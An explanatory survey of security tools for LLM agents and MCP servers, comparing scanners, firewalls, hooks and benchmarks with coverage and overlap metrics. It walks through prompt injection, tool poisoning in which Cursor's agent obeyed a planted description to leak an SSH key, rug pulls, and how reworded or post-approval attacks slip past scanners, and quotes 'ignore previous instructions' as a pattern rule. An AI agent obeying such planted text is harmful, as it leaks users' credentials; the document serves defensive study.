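# Security tools for LLM agents: what scanners, runtime firewalls, enforcement hooks and benchmarks cover, and where they overlap

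## Where can an LLM agent be attacked, and what do coverage and overlap mean?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It requests a file, a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and picks the next step. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor work this way. Agents can act on a person's files and accounts, which makes them useful but also risky, because much of what they read comes from strangers and some of that text can redirect them.

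Security companies and researchers have responded with scanners that inspect components before an agent uses them, runtime firewalls that assess live traffic, enforcement hooks that let outside code veto an action, and benchmarks that test agents and defences. What each can catch depends first on which part of the agent's work it has access to.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, opens files, runs commands and keeps the conversation history. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) studied 40 harnesses for coding agents and describes a common cycle. The harness first assembles the *context*, which is everything the model will read on this turn: standing instructions, the user's request, the history so far, project files, and a definition of each available tool. The model then proposes an action, such as calling a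 file-reading tool with a particular path. The harness checks whether to allow the call, perhaps by asking the user. If the call is allowed, the harness either runs it or routes it to the program that offers the tool. It then adds the result to the context, and the cycle starts again.

That last step causes much of the trouble, because the model uses whatever a tool returns to make its next decision, no matter who wrote it. Zhu and colleagues identify six places where an attacker can influence the loop: project files, the agent's instructions and skills, tool interfaces, stored knowledge and memory, external services, and direct user input.

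Many of those tools now arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When it announced the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The *host* is the application the person uses, and it contains the harness. The host runs one or more *clients* inside it, each of which connects to exactly one *server*. The server is a separate program that offers tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host handles consent and authorisation, and the design prevents servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another.

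The other common way to extend an agent is a *skill*, a folder of instructions for a procedure, often with scripts. According to Agent Skills, the format's official site, an agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, and then follows them, running the bundled code if needed. So a skill's description is in the model's context even when nobody uses the skill. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* warns that a malicious skill can direct the agent to send data out, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources.

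### Three attacks that consist of text

*Prompt injection* is text planted in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model cannot provide that guarantee because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both just text.

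*Tool poisoning* is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The name comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs. Invariant wrote a tool that adds two numbers, with a description containing hidden instructions to read the user's configuration file and private SSH key before using the tool, and to pass their contents in an extra argument called "sidenote". (An SSH key lets its holder log in to the user's other machines.) Cursor's agent followed the instructions. In a second test, the agent also had a trusted email tool, and the adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all mail to the attacker's address. The agent complied again, and the poisoned tool did not have to run. The separation between MCP servers did not help, because the descriptions from every connected server end up in the same context.

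In a *rug pull*, a tool is harmless until someone approves it, then becomes malicious. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration attack on WhatsApp users in which a server showed a benign description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agency adds that a server the user already trusts can often change its behavior without new approval.

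Ordinary code checks look for dangerous function calls, known malware signatures, or input that reaches a command line. A checker that reads the code of Invariant's adding function will find a correct addition, because the attack is in the documentation. The server's code never opens the private key; the agent does, using permissions the user gave it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this the "semantic attack surface", because the model chooses tools based on free-text descriptions that the protocol does not validate. Malicious instructions can also be hidden in the descriptions of a tool's individual parameters.

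Some scanners search tool descriptions for suspicious phrases. David C is wary of this approach because there are endless ways to reword an attack. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells implementers to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before any tool runs. But the protocol cannot enforce either rule, and a rug pull begins with a server that the user has decided to trust.

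### A running example: the note-taking server

Suppose a developer connects a coding agent to a remote MCP server that stores notes. The server offers one tool, `save_note`, with a one-line description, which the developer reviews and approves. Two weeks later, the server's operator adds a sentence to the description telling the agent to read the user's private SSH key before saving and include it in the note "for synchronisation". The next day, the developer asks the agent to save a summary of a meeting. The agent reads the key with its normal file-reading tool, then calls `save_note`, which sends the summary and the key to the server.

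This example is invented, but every part of it appears in the Invariant or WhatsApp demonstrations. A security tool could detect the attack at six points.

1. Installation. The developer adds the server. A check at this point can look at the publisher, the first description, and the server's code if the operator has published it.
2. Loading of the description. The harness fetches the list of tools and copies the descriptions into the context. A check here sees the same words the model will see.
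3. Update. The operator changes the description, and the new text goes through loading again.
4. Proposed call. The model asks to read the key file, and later asks to save a note that contains the key. The harness holds each request, with its arguments, before anything happens.
5. Execution. The harness runs the calls, and the operating system records a process opening the key file.
6. Network traffic. The note leaves the machine.

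There is nothing to find at moment 1 because the server is not yet malicious. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) explains that rug pulls in general get past approval because approval relies on static information, while the malicious behaviour appears only at run time. In the version it describes, the tool's behaviour changes but its description may stay the same, which makes the attack harder to detect at moments 2 and 3.

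Moment 3 is easy to catch in principle. Invariant Labs recommends *pinning*, in which the client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved description and raises an alarm when the text no longer matches. This check doesn't require interpreting the new text, but the alarm will also go off for every legitimate edit. Without pinning, the client depends on the server to report changes. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, a client may cache the tool list for a period the server suggests and may subscribe to change notices from the server, but the operator of a malicious server has no reason to send them.

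By moment 4, anyone who looks can see clear evidence of the attack. In Invariant's test, Cursor did ask for confirmation, but the dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user would have approved a call without seeing the key inside it. The attack is also hard to spot because the harm comes from combining two ordinary kinds of call. Coding agents routinely read files, and `save_note` is meant for saving notes.

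At moment 6, an outgoing proxy restricted to specific addresses, which the NSA recommends, would let the message through because the developer has approved its address. To catch the problem, a filter would have to read the message body, and Shen and colleagues note that network products for preventing data loss often do not inspect the message format that MCP uses. The July 2026 version of MCP also copies the method and tool name into the message headers, so that a gateway can authorise calls without opening the body. In this example, those headers would show only an ordinary call to `save_note`.

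### Scoring a tool, and comparing two

Suppose two scanners check 100 skills, 8 of which are harmful. Tool A flags 20 skills, and tool B flags 10, including 5 that tool A also flags.

| | Skills flagged | Harmful ones among them | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 20 | 6 | 75% | 30% | 15.2% |
| Tool B | 10 | 4 | 50% | 40% | 6.5% |
| A or B (union) | 25 | 7 | 87.5% | 28% | 19.6% |
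| A and B (intersection) | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 60% | 2.2% |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a tool flags, which is 6 of 8 for tool A. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, 6 of 20. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 14 of 92. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Tool A flags only 15% of the harmless skills, but 70% of its flags are wrong because harmless skills far outnumber harmful ones.

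Precision depends on what share of cases are harmful, so a tool's precision in a test can be a poor guide to its precision in use. *My Credentials, Please (2026)* evaluates a detector for MCP servers that misuse file access. On 300 hand-labelled cases, the layer of the detector that works on tool names flagged 199 of 205 positives and 1 of 95 negatives, for a recall of 97.1% and a precision of 99.5%. If only 100 of 10,000 cases were harmful, a tool with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch 97 of them and raise about 104 false alarms, so its precision would be below 50%.

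The *union* of two tools is everything that at least one of them flags, and the *intersection* is everything that both flag. In the table, blocking the union raises recall but also increases false alarms. Blocking only the intersection removes most of the false alarms but misses five of the eight harmful skills.

There are two usual ways to measure overlap. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of items both tools flagged by the number that either flagged, here 5 of 25, or 20%. *Conditional overlap* is the share of tool A's flagged items that tool B also flags, here 5 of A's 20 items, or 25%. In the other direction, A flags 5 of B's 10 items, or 50%. The two percentages differ because A flags more items. Real scanners show the same asymmetry. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that an analysis based on GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of what Cisco's skill scanner flagged,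 while Cisco's scanner flagged 10.2% of what the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged.

If A and B flagged skills at random, they would still share about 2 of the 100, so some overlap is expected by chance. With 20 flags against 10, the Jaccard index also cannot exceed 50%, even if A flags every skill that B flags. Overlap can be computed without knowing which skills are harmful, so a shared flag is not necessarily a correct one. In the example, both tools are wrong about two of the five skills they both flag.

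Measured agreement between scanners also depends on how a study treats missing or failed scans. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) counts them as "not positive", which can make two scanners appear to disagree when one of them did not finish. *After the Party* (2026) instead sets aside the 3,185 listings, out of 65,175, that lack a usable result from at least one of three scanners.

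*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it describes a whole system. If an attacker tries the note-taking trick on 100 agents and receives 30 keys, the rate is 30%. When Zhu and colleagues turned on auto-approve, the setting that lets an agent skip confirmations, the rate in their tests rose from 29.2% to 95.6%. The rate can fall without any detection if the model happens not to follow the planted text. A monitor with perfect recall that only writes to a log does not change the rate.

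### Coverage on paper and coverage in tests

"Coverage" has two meanings in this field. *Capability coverage* is the set of threats a tool is designed or placed to address, judging from its description. *Measured coverage* is what a tool catches when someone runs it on labelled cases. Rostamzadeh and colleagues use the word in the first sense. They mark a defence as covering a class of attack if it could reasonably detect, block or constrain that class under common assumptions, and they state that they do not assess detection accuracy.

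A "no" on paper is fairly strong evidence that a tool will miss an attack. A scanner that runs only once, at installation, will miss the note-taking attack however good its rules are. A "yes" is much weaker evidence that the tool will catch the attack in practice. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mark Cisco's MCP scanner as covering tool poisoning, which is fair, since it inspects tool descriptions for signs of it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security (2026)* then ran the scanner on 1,907 sessions from a test set of tampered MCP servers. Recall was 15.9% and the false-positive rate was 16.3%, so the scanner flagged harmful sessions no more often than harmless ones. It checked only the tool list that the server presented, and it missed reworded injections and attacks that changed only the server's code.

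This result is for the scanner running offline with its bundled pattern-matching rules. Cisco's product can also use a language model to judge the text, which might well handle rewording better, but that would not help against a server whose description never changes.

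## What kinds of security tool are there, and how do surveys sort them?

Companies sell agent security under many names, including scanner, gateway, guardrail, firewall, proxy and red-teaming platform, and the names overlap. The tools are easier to tell apart by function. The four functions differ in when a tool acts, what information it receives, and whether it can stop anything.

| Function | When it acts | What it has to go on | Can it stop an action? |
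|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Before the agent uses a component, or on a schedule | Tool descriptions, skill files, configuration, sometimes code | No, unless someone makes installation depend on the result |
| Runtime firewall | While the agent works | The prompts, replies or tool traffic that pass through it | Yes, if the traffic has to wait for its verdict |
| Enforcement hook | At a fixed point in the loop, such as just before a tool call | Whatever the harness hands over, such as the tool's name and arguments | Yes, but the verdict has to come from other code |
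| Benchmark | In a test, away from real work | A whole agent or defence, run on prepared tasks and attacks | No |

In the note-taking server example, a scan on installation day comes too early, but a second scan after the operator's edit would read the poisoned description. This is why some scanners repeat their work. Snyk, a security company, offers a background mode for its Agent Scan tool that rescans a company's machines at regular intervals and reports to the security team. Rescanning helps in this example only if a scan runs between the edit and the developer's next meeting summary.

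A firewall on the MCP traffic would receive the new description when the harness loads it, and later the `save_note` call containing the key. It would not receive the request to open the key file, because the agent makes that request through the harness's own file-reading tool, which doesn't use MCP. A hook that runs before every tool call would intercept both the file request and the `save_note` call. A benchmark might include a similar attack and measure how many agents gave up the key, but it would not protect this developer.

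### Deciding and enforcing

Firewalls and hooks do different parts of the job of blocking a call, though people often treat them as rivals. A firewall decides whether something looks harmful, using a list of patterns, a trained classifier, or a second language model. A hook is a point in the harness's program where the harness pauses, sends the details of a proposed action to outside code, and follows that code's decision. The outside code might be a three-line script that refuses any call mentioning the `.ssh` folder. It might also forward the call to a firewall and return the verdict, so that the hook enforces the firewall's decision.

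A firewall without a hook has to intercept messages somewhere else, and many use a *proxy*, a program that relays messages between client and server. Invariant Labs' *Proxying with mcp-scan proxy* documents a command that temporarily rewrote the MCP configurations on the user's machine so that calls went through Invariant's gateway. The gateway logged each call and response and checked them against rules. In the sample output, it flags personal data in a tool's reply. This proxy covers only MCP traffic, but the same rules attached to a hook could also cover the agent's built-in tools.

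A scanner's findings can also affect which tool calls are blocked at runtime. Enkrypt AI's *Open-source control plane for MCP tool traffic* describes a gateway that enforces guardrail policies on tool calls before they run. The company's separate scanner doesn't block anything itself, but its findings feed the gateway's list of approved servers and its default rules. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new layer that would combine filters and guardrails at a single enforcement point.

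A firewall attached to a hook gives a team only one check if the hook simply enforces the firewall's result. If the firewall's classifier misses a reworded injection, the hook lets the call through. The team gets a second check only if the hook also runs one of its own, such as a rule that no outgoing note may contain a private key.

### OWASP: by stage of development

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its "Top 10" lists of software risks. Through its *AI Security Solutions Initiative*, volunteers and companies maintain separate landscapes of products for LLM applications, for agents, and for *red teaming* (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses). The *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) lists open-source and commercial products under the stages of building and running an agent where they apply, and shows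 which security duties and threats each one addresses. OWASP updates this landscape quarterly.

The online directory, OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, sorts products into nine stages. "Test & Evaluate" has the most entries, with 110, followed by "Monitor" with 93 and "Operate" with 85. "Release" has the fewest, with 23. The stage counts total 568, but the directory lists only 278 products by type (238 commercial and 40 open source), so the average product appears under about two stages. An older version listed one product under eight stages.

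Sorting by stage suits a team that knows where it is in a project and wants to see what other teams buy at that point, but it gives little idea of how a product works. A program that reads a skill's files and one that attacks a running agent both fit under "Test & Evaluate", though they find different problems. A product under "Operate" may block harmful calls or only keep a record of them.

The threat labels also rest on little evidence. Vendors and projects apply through a form, and OWASP reviews the submissions for accuracy and rejects any that mention competing products. OWASP says the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Reviewing a form doesn't test the tool, so a label in the directory shows capability coverage at best, and is often the seller's own account of it.

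### MCP-DPT: by type of defence and by who should act

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort defences for MCP in two ways, one of which is by type. *Static* defences examine configurations and tool metadata before anything runs. *Runtime* defences monitor or constrain tool interactions as they happen. *Isolation* defences put boundaries between the model, its tools and the servers, so that a compromised part can do less damage. *Decision-level* defences examine how the model chose a tool and its arguments.

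The static and runtime categories correspond roughly to scanners and firewalls. Isolation adds something that the four functions leave out, because an isolating gateway or container limits the damage when something goes wrong, without detecting malice. Confining the note-taking server would achieve little, since the agent, not the server, opens the key file.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign 11 of the 13 defences they classify to a single type each, and count only two products, MindGuard and AIM-Guard-MCP, as decision-level. The types look cleanly separated partly because of how they use the labels. They mark a product called MCP-Guard as static, runtime and isolation, but its "static" part is a pattern search that forms the first stage of a proxy for live traffic. "Static" refers to a technique here, while for the other static tools it refers to when the check happens. The "decision-level"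 label also includes tools that don't always block an action. AIM-Guard-MCP can respond to danger by adding security instructions or a warning to what the model reads, but the model can still proceed, which it couldn't if a hook refused the call.

The other scheme sorts defences by who is responsible for them. It divides the MCP ecosystem into six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client software, the server that runs the tools, the network, and the registries that distribute servers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues assign each of 49 attacks a *primary* layer, the earliest point where someone has enough authority and information to prevent the attack, and a *secondary* layer, which limits the harm if prevention fails. An enforcement hook belongs to the host layer, as does the approval dialog that hid the arguments in Invariant's test.

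This scheme is the most useful for assigning responsibility, since a different organisation often controls each layer. But the primary layer is sometimes a poor place to check for an attack. For a rug pull, Rostamzadeh and colleagues put the primary defence at registration and approval, when the tool is still harmless, and the secondary defence at the host. A registry could require signed updates or a fresh review of each new version, but a developer who reads "primary" as "most effective" would focus on the initial inspection, which a rug pull is designed to pass.

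### MCP-38: by remedy

Shen and colleagues focus mainly on threats. They list 38, each backed by evidence that someone has carried out the attack in a laboratory or in practice, and sort them into five groups by the kind of countermeasure needed. Text hidden in a tool's description requires checking and cleaning descriptions. For instructions hidden in a fetched web page, the host has to keep outside content separate from commands. Rug pulls and impersonation require signatures and verified identity. Excessive permissions and drifting goals need policies enforced at run time, while data theft and runaway resource use need monitoring and quotas.

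This grouping lets an engineer go straight from a threat to a remedy, but real attacks span more than one group. The note-taking attack falls into three because it involves a changed tool, a poisoned description and data theft. This overlap is useful to a developer because any of three remedies might break the attack, but it also means that the number of groups a product addresses is not the number of attacks it stops.

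Shen and colleagues divide the tools themselves much more coarsely, into *scanners*, which analyse components before deployment, and *proxies*, which enforce policies at run time. They place three products in the first group and two in the second. The division matches how companies sell these products, but a hook inside the harness fits neither group.

### The layered survey: by location and by time

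*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers agents in general and, unlike the other schemes, also sorts threats by how much time passes between planting an attack and the harm. In the first three of its four classes, the harm comes within a single run of the model, later in the same session, or in a future session, after the attacker's text has been stored in the agent's long-term memory. The fourth class covers threats that aren't tied to any number of sessions, such as a backdoor in the model's weights that stays inactive unless a trigger appears, or a drift in the agent's behaviour without any planted text.

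The time axis shows how much history a defence needs. A firewall that checks each message separately may stop an attack that completes in one step. It is much less likely to stop a poisoned memory, because planting the memory looks like an ordinary write, using it looks like an ordinary read, and the two happen in different sessions. To catch it, someone would have to audit the memory across sessions.

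Chu crosses these classes with seven layers: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of packages and servers, and governance. Sorting 116 papers into the 28 cells gave 144 placements, because some papers belong in more than one cell. The six cells that combine the three highest layers with the two slowest time classes make up about a fifth of the grid but hold only 9 placements, or 6.3%. Seven cells contain no defence, and three of those contain documented attacks.

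These counts cover research rather than products. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check the work, and does not claim that any cell count is accurate to better than one paper. The search left out most vendor advisories and security-conference talks, and only 18 of the papers are primarily about defences. An empty cell therefore means that Chu found no published defence, but a company may well sell one.

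The time classes can also mislead a reader who thinks in calendar time. Chu's sorting rules reserve the third class for attacks that write to the agent's memory, so the note-taking rug pull would fall into one of the two fastest classes, alongside ordinary prompt injection. The attack seems slow to the developer because the server was harmless for two weeks, but the malicious sentence was added only after that, and the agent leaks the key in the same session in which it loads the sentence. The classification also doesn't indicate the remedy, which is to check the description again after approval.

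### Can one label cover attacks that need different defences?

Chu mainly criticizes existing lists for sorting attacks by type, which points people to the wrong controls. In one real incident, an MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. In another, a file in a software project caused GitHub's Copilot assistant to run an attacker's code. Chu finds that both count as "Insecure Plugin Design" (LLM07) under OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, yet the control that each attack calls for would not have stopped the other. The Postmark case calls for verifying a component's origin and contents before installing it, while the Copilot case calls for restricting what the agent can do with text that its tools return.

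The example uses a label from an earlier edition of the list. Shen and colleagues' comparison shows that LLM07 refers to system prompt leaks in the 2025 edition, so the two incidents may no longer share a label. The broader point still holds, and Shen and colleagues reached it independently. They split OWASP's "Prompt Injection" into a direct form, typed by the user, and an indirect form, hidden in outside content, because the two need different detection methods. They also found that a rug pull falls under several of OWASP's categories for agents, with no single category that fits.

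The broad categories in OWASP's Top 10 are fine for telling people which risks to worry about, but they can mislead someone choosing a product. OWASP's directory encourages that use by letting visitors sort products by Top 10 category. One entry, Radware's LLM Firewall, inspects prompts to block injection. A buyer whose agent reads tool descriptions written by strangers would need to know whether a product also inspects those descriptions, which a "prompt injection" label doesn't show.

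Chu goes further, with the proposition that a defence at one layer has no power against an attack at another. Suppose a defence examines only one layer's data and an attack changes only another layer's data, with no overlap between the two. The defence then receives the same input whether or not the attack is under way, so it cannot detect the attack any more often than chance, or whatever else is in place, already would.

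That is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Few attacks on agents stay in one layer. The note-taking attack begins in the ecosystem, with a changed description, and ends at the tool layer, with a private key in the arguments of a call. A check on tool calls could catch it there without access to the description. Chu describes several attacks that cross layers in this way and argues, correctly, that each separate filter would miss the full chain, but a defence only needs to recognise and stop one step.

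### Products that outgrow their labels

The word *scanner* causes the most confusion, because it also refers to attack tools. In *OneShield*, a description of IBM's guardrail system, DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it for software that simulates attacks on a language model to find its weaknesses, as a penetration tester does with a computer network. Their example is garak. They count such scanners as a category of guardrail, but note that guardrails act on live traffic and scanners mostly run offline. Torkura (2024), in *Emerging GenAI Security Solutions*, summarises an OWASP white paper that put the same activity under "automated benchmarking".

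For the developer in the running example, an attack-simulation tool could reveal that the coding agent tends to obey instructions planted in its input, but not that the notes server changed its description last night. A scanner that inspects components might reveal the change, but not whether it would mislead this particular agent. Some products combine functions. The OECD's *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes one that assesses a model's vulnerabilities and then applies defences automatically.

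The correct label for MCP-Scan has changed with the product. Rostamzadeh and colleagues class it as static only. Shen and colleagues call it a scanner in their text, but their table lists it as a static check plus a runtime proxy. Invariant's documentation confirms that the version with the proxy command did both. The product has since changed owners and is now called Snyk Agent Scan. Snyk's documentation lists commands to scan components and to print their descriptions, but no proxy. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, the old mcp-scan package now installs the new tool, so someone who follows an old recommendation to run MCP-Scan as a firewall will get a scanner instead.

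A "static" scanner can still run the code it is checking. To read the tool descriptions of a server that runs on the user's machine, Agent Scan has to start the server with the command in the configuration file, so scanning a malicious server runs the attacker's code. Snyk warns about this, asks for consent before starting each server in interactive use, and recommends scanning untrusted servers inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can do little damage.

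Sources also describe Promptfoo as two kinds of tool. Shen and colleagues list it as a proxy that monitors traffic and controls access by role. When OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had agreed to buy the company, it described a platform for finding and fixing weaknesses during development, with a widely used open-source program for evaluating and red-teaming LLM applications. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. Both descriptions can be right, because Shen and colleagues' table lists Promptfoo's MCP proxy, which is separate from the open-source program. Installing the testing program alone would leave an agent's live traffic unmonitored.

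## How do scanners work, and how much do they catch?

Scanners look for malice, where the author of a server or skill intends to harm the user, and for vulnerabilities, where an honest author makes a mistake that a third party can exploit, such as pasting a file name straight into a shell command. Products often report both in one list, but most tests cover only one, so a detection rate means little unless you know which problem was tested.

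Products also combine methods. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* has three engines: pattern rules, a language model that evaluates text, and Cisco's commercial cloud service. Users can run these together or separately, and the scanner can also analyse a server's source code. Two teams that both used it may therefore have run quite different checks.

### Pattern rules

The simplest method searches text for known bad patterns. Cisco writes its rules in YARA, a language from malware analysis. Each rule lists strings and the combination of them that triggers an alert. A rule for tool descriptions might look for "ignore previous instructions", and one for code might look for a function that runs shell commands. This method needs only the text and gives the same answer every time.

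*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often such alerts are right. Kraishan downloaded the whole public MCP registry, obtained source code for 14,353 servers, and applied 31 patterns covering eight kinds of problem. Tool poisoning produced no alerts, and Kraishan checked 42 alerts by hand for each of the other seven kinds. Overall, 56% were correct, but the figure was 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version and only 17% for command injection. A missing version number is visible in a single line, while whether a shell command is dangerous depends on where its input comes from, which may be several functions away.

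Pattern rules cannot follow that path or recognise a reworded instruction. Kraishan's poisoning rules cover orders to read credential files before acting, so in the note-taking example, a scan after the edit might well flag the operator's new sentence as written, but a paraphrase could get through.

### A language model as judge

A language model can often recognise a harmful request even when the wording is unfamiliar. It would probably flag the new description of `save_note`, because a notes tool doesn't need a private key. But some scanners give the model only the tool descriptions, so it can't judge anything else.

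*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's scanner, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 that two security experts had checked and found free of the same kinds of flaw. The scanner flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers (27%) and 32 of the sound ones (25%). The flaws were in the code, which the judge did not read, and it flagged legitimately powerful tools as unsafe. A stronger model would not help much here, because the tool descriptions don't contain evidence of the flaws. The test is somewhat unfair to Cisco, which presents the scanner mainly as a way to find malicious tools.

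Models can disagree about which vulnerabilities are real even when they can read the source code. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent built on Google's Gemini reviewed the code of about 19,000 MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent, using the same model, removed obvious hallucinations and kept just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked a random sample of 2,287 of those and upheld only 438, or 19%. Haiku may have rejected some real flaws, but the two models clearly applied different standards.

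The wording of a scanner's question to the model also affects what it catches. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether tools' descriptions matched their code. When asked whether the two were consistent, the model found 47% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alerts were correct. When asked whether they were *in*consistent, it found every mismatch, but the share of correct alerts fell to 79%. Their own scanner, DCIChecker, asks both questions and has the model resolve any conflict between the answers. On real tools, the answers conflicted in 38% of cases.

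### Comparing the description with the code

DCIChecker looks for tools whose behavior doesn't match their descriptions. It finds each tool in a server's source code, extracts the description, and follows function calls up to three levels deep to collect the code the tool uses. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests. The model then compares the description with the collected code and the list. This method could expose a tool that is described as searching local files but also uploads every query, which a check of the description alone would miss.

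In a test by Shi and colleagues, DCIChecker caught 263 of 280 artificial mismatches, which a language model had written and a person had selected. Snyk's Agent Scan caught 69, the general code analysers Bandit and Semgrep caught 58 and 12, and another MCP scanner, MCP-Shield, caught 8. None of those four products was designed for this task, so their low counts reflect a gap in coverage more than poor performance.

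DCIChecker had 96% precision and 97% recall on real tools, but the sampling inflates the recall figure. Shi and colleagues hand-checked 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, although it passes about eight times as many tools as it flags. Five of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch. At that rate, about 380 of the roughly 15,100 tools it passed in the full survey would have mismatches, and recall would be closer to 83%, which is still good.

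Most mismatches are not attacks, though. DCIChecker flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault was a description that promised features the code lacked. One tool offered weather forecasts but fetched exchange rates. About a quarter of cases involved undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data out. A team that blocked every server with a mismatch would lose about a third of them, mostly because of bad documentation.

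The method also needs source code, which the operator of the remote notes server may never have published, and DCIChecker reads only Python. Even with the code, DCIChecker would find a function that stores whatever text it receives, which is what a notes tool should do. It might detect that the promised "synchronisation" does not exist, but the theft happens in the agent, which reads the key and passes it to the tool.

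### Stored fingerprints

A scanner can also do the pinning that Invariant Labs recommended by comparing a stored hash of each tool's definition with the current one. Snyk lists this among Agent Scan's features. The method needs an earlier version of the definition, but no source code. It would certainly flag the edit to `save_note` if a scan ran in time.

Without a check for changes to a tool's definition, a client may never notice them. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, clients typically do not fetch and verify the full definition again each time they call a tool. A tool can keep its name and version number while everything else about it changes.

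A fingerprint cannot show that the first version was already malicious, or that the server's behaviour has changed while its description has stayed the same. It also cannot distinguish harmful edits from routine ones, which are very common. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning that their description or destination changed but their identifiers did not. More worryingly, 370 servers in the same survey had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

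Changes also come fast, with a median of zero days to the first change among servers that changed at all. A developer who gets an alarm for every edit may soon start approving edits without reading them, so it helps to combine the fingerprint with a check of the new text. The registry does not store tool definitions, so each client or scanner has to keep its own fingerprints.

### Running the server to probe it

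The last method starts the server and tests how it behaves. This can reveal problems that reading the code cannot, partly because the running server may differ from the published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study that probes servers on the public internet, lists version differences, wrappers around the program, and the operator's settings as reasons for this mismatch.

MCPSafetyScanner does this with three language-model agents, a "hacker", an "auditor" and a "supervisor". According to *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they probe a server through its own tools, look up related threats and write a report. On Sun and colleagues' 260 servers, the scanner flagged more sound servers (56 of 130) than vulnerable ones (47 of 130). The agents often failed to reach the vulnerable function because they did not know where it was, and often treated normal abilities, such as opening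 files, as signs of compromise.

VIPER-MCP, Sun and colleagues' own scanner, first searches the code for a path from a tool's input to a dangerous operation. An agent then tries to trigger that operation, and VIPER-MCP reports a flaw only when it observes the effect. It found 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. However, VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the 130. Even if all ten of its misses were among the other 63, it found 84% of those, still far better than the alternatives. It takes about 15 minutes per server, needs source code, and covers only three kinds of flaw.

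Probing would do little against the note-taking attack. A scanner that called `save_note` with a test note would find nothing wrong, because the malicious sentence has an effect only when an agent reads it and has a key to hand over. A useful probe would need a realistic agent with a decoy key. A server may also behave normally until after the test, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

### Tests on malicious servers

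*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two scanners on malicious servers. Its generator combined ready-made harmful and harmless parts into 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 attack categories. The categories depend on which part of the server carries the attack. Besides tools, an MCP server can offer *resources*, which are data such as files or logs, and *prompts*, which are ready-made requests for the user to pick.

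MCP-Scan, the predecessor of Agent Scan, detected 4 of the 120. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, which is what MCP-Scan mainly examined. Since ten servers belonged to that category, it missed at least six even there. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language-model agent inspect configuration files and source code, did much better:

| Part of the server carrying the attack | Detected by AI-Infra-Guard, out of 10 |
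|---|---|
| Start-up code | 10 |
| Resource code | 10 |
| Prompt code | 10 |
| Launch and connection settings | 8 |
| Tool code | 7 |
| Resource output | 7 |
| Prompt descriptions | 5 |
| Tool descriptions | 4 |
| Tool output | 2 |
| Server name and description | 0 |
| Resource descriptions | 0 |

The scanner caught 37 of the 40 servers with malicious code, but only 9 of the 40 with malicious names or descriptions. Zhao and colleagues report that it is also weak on the twelfth category, prompts whose output distorts the user's request. So a scanner can be good at finding malicious code but poor at finding malicious text, even when a language model reads both.

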